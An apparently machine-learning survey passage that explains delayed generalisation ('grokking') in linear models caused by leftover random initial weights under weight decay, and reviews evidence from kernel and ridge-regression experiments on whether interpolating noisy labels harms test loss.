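Most of the analyses of training over time start the weights at zero. In practice, people usually start them at random values, and gradient descent can then end at a poor model even when every label is exactly right. This happens because gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights outside the span of the training examples, unless training includes weight decay, a ridge penalty applied at every step.

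If each starting weight has mean zero and variance ν², this leftover part adds ν² · trace((I − P)Σ) to the expected excess risk, by the error identity. On average, training leaves a share λ⋆/(λ_i + λ⋆) of the starting weight in direction i, where λ⋆ is the effective penalty, so the added risk is about ν²nλ⋆. The table applies this to three kinds of features, each with 100 examples.

| Feature variances | Variance of the starting model's predictions | Leftover cost after training | Share left | Fitted noise |
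|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of 1,000 directions | 1,000ν² | 900ν² | 90% | 0.11σ² |
| 1 in five directions, 0.001 in 10,000 | 15ν² | 10.4ν² | 69% | 0.05σ² |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … without end | 1.64ν² | 0.024ν² | 1.5% | 1.0σ² |

The harm from fitting label noise is small when the harm from random starting weights is large, and vice versa. Thousands of low-variance directions spread the label noise so thinly that fitting it does little damage, but 100 examples determine very few of those directions, so most of the random starting weights survive training. When direction i has variance 1/i², fitting the noise adds as much test loss as the noise itself, while the loss from the leftover starting weights shrinks like 1/n as the number of examples n grows. Starting the weights at zero avoids this leftover loss.

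### Why weight decay repairs the damage slowly

With weight decay of strength μ, the update becomes

θ_(t+1) = (1 − ημ)θ_t + (η/n)Xᵀ(y − Xθ_t).

Outside the span the last term is zero, so after t steps the leftover weights are (1 − ημ)^t times their starting values. Inside the span, each step multiplies the gap to the final weights by 1 − η(s + μ) in a direction with sample variance s. If μ is far below s_min, the smallest positive sample variance, the training error vanishes long before the decay has removed the leftover weights. Test loss then stays high for a long time before it improves. Researchers call this pattern grokking, a name from 2022 experiments in which a small transformer learned arithmetic-like tasks.

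Xu and colleagues prove that the whole sequence occurs in linear regression on any fixed set of features. Their labels are exactly φ(x)ᵀθ*, and the starting weights are Gaussian with variance ν². The simplest case has θ* = 0. For small enough steps, they show three things:

- The training loss is at most (L/2)(1 − ηs_min − ημ)^(2t)|θ_0|², where L is the average squared length of the training feature vectors.
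- The population loss is at least λ_min(Σ)(1 − ημ)^(2t)(p − n)ν²/2, where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(p − n)/32).
- The length of the weight vector is at most (1 − ημ)^t|θ_0|, so the model tends to the zero function, which is the right answer here.

Their training loss has a factor of one half that their population loss lacks. The second bound holds because the leftover weights fill at least p − n dimensions, so their squared length is at least about (p − n)ν², and each unit of squared length adds at least λ_min(Σ) to the population loss.

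For a general θ*, each stage needs its own conditions. In the table, ε is the target loss, c is the loss level that counts as poor, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and b is the maximum length of a feature vector.

| Stage | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss falls below ε | p at least of order \|θ*\|²/ν² and ln(1/δ); μ at most about ε/\|θ*\|² and b√ε/\|θ*\| | The start must be longer than θ*, and the penalised solution must still fit the labels |
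| Population loss stays above c | p − n at least 8\|θ*\|²/ν², 8c/(λ_min(Σ)ν²) and 32 ln(2/δ) | The leftover weights must outweigh θ* |
| Population loss ends below ε | n at least of order b⁴\|θ*\|⁴ ln(1/δ)/ε²; small μ | The final model must perform on new data as it does on the training data |

The first stage takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηs_min), up to a logarithmic factor, and the second takes a number proportional to 1/(ημ). Lowering the weight decay μ can therefore make the delay arbitrarily long. The argument for the last stage is that the penalised solution is never longer than θ*, and with enough examples every weight vector that short has a population loss of at most twice its training loss plus ε.

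### The default case, step by step

Xu and colleagues test this with n = 100, p = 1,000, ν² = 1, a step size of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The features are Gaussian with variance 1/p, and θ* has length 1. The leftover weights add (p − n)ν²/p, or 0.9, to the test loss. The sample variances lie between about 0.005 and 0.017, so even along the slowest direction in the span, learning is nearly fifty times faster than the decay. The table below shows the course of training predicted by large-sample formulas. The last column is the share of test predictions within 0.1 of the truth.

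| Step | Training loss | Population loss | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 215 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 9% |
| 1,000 | below 0.000001 | 0.74 | 9% |
| 10,000 | below 0.000001 | 0.12 | 22% |
| 22,500 | below 0.000001 | 0.011 | 66% |
| 30,000 | below 0.000001 | 0.003 | 93% |
| No limit | below 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 99.9% |
| Always predicting zero | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 99.8% |

The loss left over from the starting weights is 0.9e^(−0.0002t), which reaches 0.01 after about 22,500 steps. The table shows 0.011 because unseen signal adds 0.0009. Xu and colleagues derive looser bounds for Gaussian features. Under these bounds, the first stage ends by about step 1,500 and the recovery comes no earlier than about step 12,000, a delay of more than 10,000 steps.

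Their simulations show the same pattern. The recovery time is inversely proportional to the decay and grows with the logarithm of the starting variance. By the formula, raising ν² from 1 to 100 adds 23,000 steps. Using 10,000 features instead of 1,000 adds fewer than 500, because the leftover test loss rises only from 0.9 to 0.99. More examples shorten the delay between fitting the training data and recovering, because the fit comes later and the recovery comes sooner. With 500 examples instead of 100, the training loss takes about 1,400 steps to reach 0.01 instead of 215, and the recovery takes about 19,600 steps instead of 22,500.

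Xu and colleagues also trained the output weights of 10,000 random ReLU features on 100 examples with 100 inputs each, using a weight decay of 0.00001. The target was a single ReLU neuron, which the features can only approximate, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The test loss still fell long after the training loss. A smaller weight decay lengthened the delay and a smaller sample sped up the fit, while extra width made little difference. Larger initial first-layer weights widened the gap between test and training loss during the plateau but did not lengthen the plateau much. With random Fourier features, they needed careful tuning to see the delay at all.

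### What the late recovery amounts to

In the default case, a model that always predicts zero already meets both thresholds. Its population loss is 0.001, a tenth of the level that counts as success. The late fall in test loss therefore comes almost entirely from removing the effect of the random starting weights. The trained model ends with a loss of 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for the zero predictor, so it has learned about a tenth of a very small signal.

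The theorem's last stage does not apply to this run, which has only 100 examples. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing a loss of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence requires about 200 million. The other two stages require far fewer, and the default case easily meets their conditions.

When the features have equal variance, the theorem cannot guarantee a loss below that of always predicting zero, because the condition on n, combined with p > n, forces ε to be more than 45√p times that loss. The guarantee is useful only when a few directions hold much of the variance and the target lies along them. The model can then learn the target from n examples while the weights along thousands of weaker directions keep their random starting values.

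In such cases, however, the lower bound on the loss becomes weak, because it treats the variance in every leftover direction as equal to the smallest eigenvalue. With 1,000 features of variance 1/i², 100 examples and ν² = 1, the bound is 0.00045, while the loss from the leftover directions is about 0.022. With infinitely many features, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound is uninformative.

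Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, removes this weakness with an exact solution for linear models, which weights each leftover direction by its full population variance. Kim also tested the mechanism in a model with 60 weights, 20 inputs and 8 examples. Multiplying the leftover part by a factor between 0.03 and 30 in the middle of training left every training prediction unchanged up to rounding error, but shifted the recovery by the predicted number of steps, about 480 for each factor of e. Momentum, which carries over a fraction β of each step to the next, multiplies the recovery time by about 1 − β when the penalty is applied through the gradient.

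Kim points out that weight decay moves the model towards the penalised solution, which need not be a good one. The test loss can fall below its final value and then rise again. Take the earlier problem with true weights (2, 0) and one training example with features (1, 1), now with the clean label 2. If training starts at (2, −2), gradient descent fits the label at (3, −1), where the excess risk is 2 for features of variance 1. A very small decay then moves the weights slowly towards (1, 1). They pass through (2, 0), where the excess risk is zero, and end with an excess risk of 2 again.

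Label noise also changes the end point. Xu and colleagues ran one experiment with noisy labels, in which the delay still appeared and its length hardly depended on the noise level, but their proof does not cover noise. They note that when the features cannot represent the target, an arbitrarily small decay may prevent good generalisation entirely. With a vanishing decay, the end point is the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits the noise, and the resulting error depends on the covariance spectrum and can be large. A vanishing decay therefore removes the effect of the random starting weights but gives the least protection against label noise.

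### A delay without weight decay

Grokking does not always require leftover weights. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies linear regression with clean labels, Gaussian inputs of equal variance and no weight decay. When γ = p/n is below 1, the examples span the whole weight space, so both losses go to zero. The training loss counts error in each direction in proportion to its sample variance, while the population loss counts all directions equally. Error shrinks slowest in the directions with the least sample variance, so late in training the population loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √γ)², which is about 12 at γ = 0.5 and 380 at γ = 0.9.

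They count a prediction as correct when its squared error is below a fixed threshold, and measure the delay between 95 per cent accuracy on training data and on new data. For a very small threshold and a step size η₀ it is

ln(1/(1 − √γ)) / (2η₀(1 − √γ)²).

With a step size of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps at γ = 0.1, 720 at γ = 0.5 and 56,000 at γ = 0.9. The loss falls smoothly throughout. Levi and colleagues conclude that the sudden jump in accuracy comes from the threshold, not from a change in what the model has learned. The same is true of the default case above, where accuracy stays near 9 per cent for a thousand steps while the loss falls. At about the same time, *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reported late generalisation in linear models and Gaussian processes, and found that adding irrelevant inputs lengthens the delay.

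In the model of Levi and colleagues, when γ > 1, the population loss stops falling at a fraction 1 − 1/γ of its starting value, which is one third at γ = 1.5. The true and starting weights have the same variance, so half of the remaining loss comes from the starting weights and half from the part of the true weights that the training data do not determine. Starting at zero would remove only the half that comes from the starting weights.

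Levi and colleagues say that noise in the training labels would leave the dynamics unchanged and add only a constant to the population loss. This understates the effect near the threshold, because the noise also changes the weights that training reaches. At γ = 0.9, fitting the noise eventually adds 9σ² to the population loss.

### Fourier features that never recover

In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained a linear model to compute a − b modulo 97 from a and b. Its test accuracy fell short and never recovered, although the labels were exact and the features could express the target. The model was trained on 3,763 of the 9,409 possible pairs. Its features were the waves cos(2π(ra + sb)/97) and sin(2π(ra + sb)/97) for all whole numbers r and s between −M and M, which gives q = (2M + 1)² independent functions. The target was the angle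 2π(a − b)/97, which a single wave in the set expresses exactly.

They trained the output weights by gradient descent with a step size of 0.05, a decay of 0.01 and a starting variance of 25. The table gives the highest accuracy on the remaining pairs reached in 60,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds.

| M | Independent features q | q/n | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,369 | 0.36 | 99.9% |
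| 21 | 1,849 | 0.49 | 99.2% |
| 24 | 2,401 | 0.64 | 91.2% |
| 28 | 3,249 | 0.86 | 50.6% |
| 32 | 4,225 | 1.12 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 6,561 | 1.74 | 6.6% |

The starting weights cannot explain these failures. With this step size and weight decay, the part left over from the starting weights shrinks by a factor of e every 2,000 steps, so it is negligible well before training ends. In a run with M = 24, its length fell from 228 to 0.001 in about 25,000 steps, but the accuracy had already levelled off at 91 per cent by step 10,000.

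The final error was also high. Kam and colleagues show that it depends on how much of the target lies along directions whose sample variance is below the decay, because the penalised solution never learns those directions. For M = 24 the smallest sample variance was about 0.001, below the decay of 0.01 (0.005 after correcting for duplicated features). With fewer independent features than examples and noise-free labels, unpenalised regression would recover the target exactly, so the losses at M = 24 and M = 28 come from the decay. Levi and colleagues find the same pattern with Gaussian inputs, where a small decay leaves a population loss that grows like 1/(1 − γ)³ as γ approaches 1. When q exceeds n, the part of the target in directions absent from the training data adds to the error. Too much decay also prevents recovery in the nearly linear model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking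 Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026), which generalises late without any decay.

Kam and colleagues attribute the contrast with Xu and colleagues to the structure of the features. In their view, random features grok because the extra directions carry some of the signal, while the extra waves carry none. But the theorem does not predict recovery here. The squared length of each feature vector is q, so for M = 32 the condition on n requires about 18 million examples, before constants, to guarantee a loss even as low as that of always predicting zero. Random Gaussian features would also fail on a target of this size. If the true weights in the default case above were long enough to give the target a variance of 1, the final loss would be about 0.9, because 100 examples reveal only a tenth of the signal. The Gaussian runs appear to succeed mainly because their target is so small that removing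 the effect of the starting weights is enough.

A second experiment kept M = 32 but set all waves above a chosen frequency to zero. Accuracy was 100 per cent with 1,089 waves active and 18.5 per cent with all 4,225. Masking also lowers the effective ratio of features to examples, because a feature that is always zero has no effect on predictions and the masked model is therefore equivalent to one with a smaller M. Kam and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that the active waves matter and the ratio does not.

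The accuracy test is also strict, since a prediction counts as correct only if its angle is within π/97, or 1.9 degrees, of the correct angle. If the angular errors are roughly bell-shaped, an accuracy of 18.5 per cent corresponds to a typical error of about 8 degrees, far smaller than random guessing would give.

All of these runs use the same modulus, target, sample size and weight decay. Kam and colleagues expect the delay to return as the decay goes to zero, and their preliminary runs without decay are consistent with this. When q < n, the delay must return because gradient descent eventually learns every direction. When q > n, the unseen signal remains however long training lasts, and without decay the random start remains too.

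## Tests on real data: measured spectra and added label noise

The formulas depend on the covariance spectrum, the target and the noise variance, which are unknown for real data sets. Researchers can measure the harm from fitting the training data exactly without using the formulas, by comparing the interpolator with penalised or early-stopped models on held-out examples. They can also estimate the spectrum and the target from a sample, then check whether the formulas predict the measured loss. In both cases, they can add label noise of known size and see how the result changes.

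### Kernels and random features on images

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning*, fitted Gaussian and Laplace kernels to six real data sets, including handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and speech recordings (TIMIT). They tracked test error as the training error went to zero to measure how much stopping early would help. It helped little or not at all, because the exact interpolator was at or close to the best test error in all cases. With the Laplace kernel, test error fell and then levelled off on every data set.

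Clean labels could explain this, so the researchers also replaced a share of the labels at random. With ten classes and 10 per cent of labels replaced, even a perfect classifier errs on 9 per cent of the noisy test labels. The interpolator's error rose roughly in line with this minimum on both MNIST and TIMIT. In a synthetic problem where the best possible error was 15.9 per cent, the interpolator stayed within 5 per cent of the best possible error, even with noise added.

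These results look far better than one would expect from the ασ² limit for power-law spectra, partly because they are classification errors. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and 10 per cent are replaced at random. The average label is then 0.9 or −0.9, depending on the true class, and the noise variance is 0.19. If α is 1.3, fitting the noise adds 0.3 × 0.19 to the squared error, so predictions are typically off by about 0.24, but an error must exceed 0.9 to change the predicted class. Fitting the noise therefore raises the squared loss by 30 per cent and barely changes the classification error.

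Belkin and colleagues also counted the passes through the data that their accelerated form of SGD needed to classify every training example correctly. On MNIST, the Laplace kernel needed 4 passes with the true labels and 7 with random ones, while the Gaussian kernel needed 20 with the true labels and 873 with random ones. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster than the Laplace kernel's, and gradient methods fit low-variance directions last, so a Gaussian kernel trained for an ordinary length of time has probably not fitted all of the noise.

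The peak at the interpolation threshold also appears on images. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), from Belkin's group, reports that with random Fourier features and 10,000 MNIST training images, test loss fell as features were added, rose to a peak at 10,000 features and fell again. Liu and colleagues found the same shape with 600 images of the digits 3 and 7. Their peak came at 300 random frequencies, which give 600 features because each frequency supplies a sine and a cosine.

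### More features and more data with a tuned penalty

Neither experiment tuned the ridge penalty at each size. In *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) prove that with the best penalty, adding random features or examples cannot raise the test loss, whatever the spectrum and target. Nakkiran and colleagues had proved this for equal variances and conjectured that it held more generally.

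The proof uses a formula for the loss. Let z be the sum of the learnabilities L_i and q the sum of their squares, and let s_i again be the target's variance along direction i. With n examples and p features,

loss ≈ [σ² + Σ (1 − L_i)(1 − cL_i)s_i] / [1 − q/n − (z − q)²/(n(p − q))], where c = (p − z)/(p − q).

Suppose we increase n or p and adjust the ridge penalty to keep the effective penalty κ fixed. The model then learns each direction to the same degree, so L_i, z and q do not change. Since q is at most z, c rises with p, which lowers the numerator. The denominator rises with both n and p. The loss therefore falls, and the best penalty at the new size does at least as well as this one. Keeping κ fixed requires a ridge penalty of κ(1 − z/p)(n − z), which stays at or above zero as n and p grow.

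The theorem is about the formula, which assumes independent Gaussian features. That assumption does not hold in the two-feature problem where adding a second example slightly raises the loss at the best penalty.

Simon and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which they labelled by whether the object shown can be ridden, as a horse or ship can. They computed random ReLU features, varied their number from 10 to 10,000, and drew the features 45 times at each setting. The formula used eigenvalues and target components from 30,000 images. With 256 training images, the measured training and test losses closely matched the formula's predictions, and at the best penalty the test loss fell steadily as they added features.

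### Data where the best penalty is zero or negative

A tuned penalty can be small. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (2020), Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez predicted ten clinical measurements of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes in the liver. They chose the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after fitting it to the rest.

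With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty was clearly best and very small penalties did much worse. Each fit used about 58 rats, so a model with 50 genes was close to its threshold. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty Kobak and colleagues tried gave the lowest loss for five of the ten measurements. For four others the best penalty was larger, but a penalty near zero did almost as well. They attribute this to targets that lie along high-variance directions, in which case the low-variance directions already provide enough shrinkage.

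They tested negative penalties on MNIST, using 64 training images, 2,000 random Fourier features and the digit itself, from 0 to 9, as the label. Among penalties of zero or more, zero was best. A penalty of about −80, added to the total squared error, did better still, but by at most about 7 per cent on average. This average covers only the 80 of 100 training sets whose smallest squared singular value was above 100. The loss diverges when the penalty cancels that value, which was as low as 40 in one set. Over all 100 sets, the average loss improved only until the penalty reached about −35.

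Interpolation did little harm here compared with the best ridge model, but the predictions were poor. The digits have a variance of about 8, and the test loss was about 4.5, so the model explained less than half of the variance.

Later papers study negative penalties further. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) examines how the best penalty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, p/n, the feature correlations and the target, and *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) treats negative penalties as a correction for over-shrinkage.

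### A condition for interpolation to be best

Simon and colleagues also give a condition under which the best penalty is zero for kernels with power-law eigenvalues. They assume that the eigenvalues are λ_i = i^(−α) and that the target's variance along direction i is s_i = i^(−β), at least beyond some index. A large β means the target lies mostly along the directions with large eigenvalues.

A ridge model uses only part of its n units of learnability. If r is the share it leaves unused, the learnabilities add up to (1 − r)n, and the training loss is r² times the population loss. The interpolator has r = 0. For large n, the integrals used for power laws give

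E_0 = α/(1 + (α − 1)r),

and a missed signal proportional to ((1 − r)n)^(−(β − 1)). Take the interpolator's loss on noise-free labels as the unit, and let η be the noise variance in this unit. Then

loss = [(1 − r)^(−(β − 1)) + αη] / [1 + (α − 1)r].

A larger penalty raises the numerator, because the model misses more signal, and also raises the denominator, because the model fits less noise and amplifies its errors less. Comparing the two rates at r = 0 gives the condition of Simon and colleagues. The interpolator is the best ridge model for large n exactly when

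η ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

So β must be at least α, and the noise must be small compared with the interpolator's noise-free loss. For α = 1.2 and β = 1.3, the limit on η is 0.42. The table gives the loss for these exponents.

| Training loss as a share of population loss | No label noise | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interpolator) | 1.00 | 2.20 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.19 | 6.89 |
| 0.04 | 1.03 | 2.18 | 6.80 |
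| 0.25 | 1.12 | 2.21 | 6.57 |
| 0.64 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 6.57 |

Without noise, a model whose training loss is a quarter of its population loss does 12 per cent worse than the interpolator. Simon and colleagues call this obligatory overfitting. In benign overfitting, by contrast, fitting the noise is harmless in the limit but not necessary. With η = 1 the best ratio of training to population loss is about 0.06, but the interpolator is only 1 per cent worse than the best ridge model, and with η = 5 it is 7 per cent worse. The interpolator's loss is never more than α times that of the best ridge model, or 20 per cent higher here, so the choice of penalty matters little when α is close to 1.

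The noise-free loss shrinks like n^(−(β − 1)) with sample size n, so if the noise variance is fixed, η grows without bound. Simon and colleagues keep η constant by shrinking the noise variance in proportion to the noise-free loss. With fixed noise, zero penalty can be best only up to some sample size, because as n grows the interpolator's loss approaches ασ², while the best ridge model's loss approaches σ².

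### Measured exponents and added label noise

To apply the condition, Simon and colleagues had to measure α and β. They found that the obvious method, fitting a line on logarithmic axes to the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for the whole data set, was inaccurate. On 2,000 synthetic examples with α = 1.1 and β = 1.3, it gave estimates of 0.90 and 1.37. Only the first few sample eigenvalues were accurate, and in real data the first few usually do not follow the power law.

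They instead estimated α and β indirectly. The interpolator's effective penalty falls like n^(−α) and can be estimated by one over the trace of the inverse kernel matrix, so the rate at which this estimate falls with n gives α. If the labels have no noise, the interpolator's test loss falls like n^(−(β − 1)), which gives β. On the synthetic data, this method gave α = 1.13 and β = 1.30.

The tests on real data used MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with the kernel that describes a very wide convolutional network in lazy training. For each data set, ridge regression was run on the ten class labels with a range of penalties, and the test loss was plotted against the ratio of training loss to test loss.

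With the original labels, test loss was lowest at a ratio close to zero, so interpolation was the best choice or nearly so. When Simon and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the labels, the best ratio moved above zero, as the condition predicts. The predicted curves followed the measured ones over the whole range of penalties. Only the shape of the curves is evidence for the theory, because the researchers had set each curve's height to match the measured loss at zero training error.

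### Features taken from trained networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested features closer to those used in practice. The features were the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights, taken from standard image networks (ResNets) either at random starting weights or after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Regression on the pretrained features misclassified 6.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 4.3 per cent when the whole network was trained further and 14.0 per cent for regression on the last layer's outputs alone.

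They asked whether the training data alone can predict the test loss. Since the training loss is r² times the population loss, dividing it by r² recovers the population loss, and r is computable. With a penalty μ on the average squared error, r is the average of μ/(μ + s_i) over the n sample eigenvalues s_i. The resulting estimate is a classical one called generalised cross-validation. As the penalty goes to zero, the training loss and r² both vanish, but their ratio tends to

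n · yᵀK⁻²y / (trace K⁻¹)²,

where K = XXᵀ is the kernel matrix. One can therefore estimate the interpolator's test loss from the same labels that it fits exactly.

Over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, more than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured loss, in both absolute and relative terms. The errors were largest at small penalties. On five pairs of data set and network, the correlation between prediction and measurement was between 0.979 and 0.999.

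Two older kinds of estimate did worse. One uses the spectrum but assumes that the target has no preferred direction, and its correlation with the measured loss ranged from 0.08 to 0.98. The other uses the length of the fitted weight vector divided by √n, and its correlation was negative on every data set, between −0.48 and −0.79. The weight vector's length grew quickly as examples were added, even while the test loss fell. Belkin and colleagues had already proved that, with noisy labels, the length of the weight vector in any Gaussian-kernel model that fits the data must grow almost exponentially with n.

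Wei and colleagues also estimated power-law exponents. The first two columns of the next table give their estimates, converted to α and β. The last two give predictions from the formula of Simon and colleagues for the case without label noise.

| Data and features | α | β | Best ratio of training to population loss | Interpolator's loss relative to best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained | 1.66 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.17 |
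| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, untrained | 1.54 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 1.27 | 1.18 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100, untrained | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 1.03 |
| Food-101, pretrained | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.27 | 1.04 |

In every row β is below α, so a positive penalty should be best even with perfect labels. For the pretrained features the predicted gain from the penalty is only 1 to 4 per cent, while for the untrained ones the interpolator is 17 to 39 per cent worse than the best ridge model. Simon and colleagues found interpolation best on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but with a different kernel. The exponents depend on both the target and the features, so the data set alone does not determine whether interpolation harms test loss.

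Pretraining also makes label noise less harmful. Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained features decay more slowly, contrary to the common intuition that pretraining compresses the data into fewer directions. On CIFAR-10, the decay exponent α falls from 1.54 to 1.27, so the limiting excess risk from noise, (α − 1)σ², halves. The pretrained features also place more of the target along directions with large eigenvalues, which outweighs the slower decay and lets the loss fall faster as the sample grows.

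Fitting noise does more harm with some other features of real images. With the random ReLU features of handwritten digits that Imanov and colleagues used, it added about 1.3σ² to the test loss, whereas an α of 1.3 with the same ten features per example would add only about 0.4σ².

### Limits of tests on finite data

Simon and colleagues infer that their image sets have almost no label noise, because the interpolator's test loss falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Noise of fixed variance would make the loss level off at ασ², but a small amount would be too slight to notice at the sample sizes tested. Suppose that α = 1.2, β = 1.3, and the interpolator's loss on clean labels is 0.2 with 1,000 examples and 0.1 with 10,000. Noise of variance 0.004 adds about 0.005 to both losses and changes the measured slope only from 0.30 to 0.29. With 10,000 examples, η is 0.04, so the interpolator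 beats every ridge model. By the formula, η passes the limit of 0.42 at about 25 million examples, and a positive penalty is best from then on. Interpolation can therefore be the best choice at every sample size tested and still be tempered in the limit.

Wei and colleagues show that fitting these models cannot separate noise from signal. They add to every example a feature equal to √t times its label noise, with a true weight of 1/√t, which makes the labels an exact linear function of the features. As t goes to zero, the new feature becomes too weak for the model to use, and ridge regression makes the same predictions as before at every penalty. So a noisy problem behaves exactly like a noise-free one with a complicated target. Generalised cross-validation predicts the total loss correctly in either case, but it cannot show how much of that loss more data would remove.

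Small errors in the exponents matter because the condition divides by α − 1. For the synthetic data of Simon and colleagues, the true exponents allow η up to 1.8, but the estimates of 1.13 and 1.30 allow only 1.2. The direct method estimates α at 0.90, which would imply an infinite total variance, so the condition does not apply. Predictions from a measured spectrum also tend to need far more data than the model trains on. For example, the CIFAR-10 curves for 256 training examples relied on 30,000 images. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* lists the need to decompose the kernel on the full data set as a limitation of its theory. Generalised cross-validation avoids this need, but the error bound that Wei and colleagues prove for it grows as the penalty shrinks, so the bound gives no guarantee for the interpolator.

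Most of the evidence also comes from image classification recast as regression, where the labels are unusually clean. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that under 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, whereas the best error that Belkin and colleagues cite for TIMIT, a speech task, is over 30 per cent. Among these tests, only the gene-expression data, from just 64 rats, provide a real regression task with measured quantities as labels. That test compared the model with the best penalty in cross-validation, which does not show how far the model's loss was from the lowest possible.
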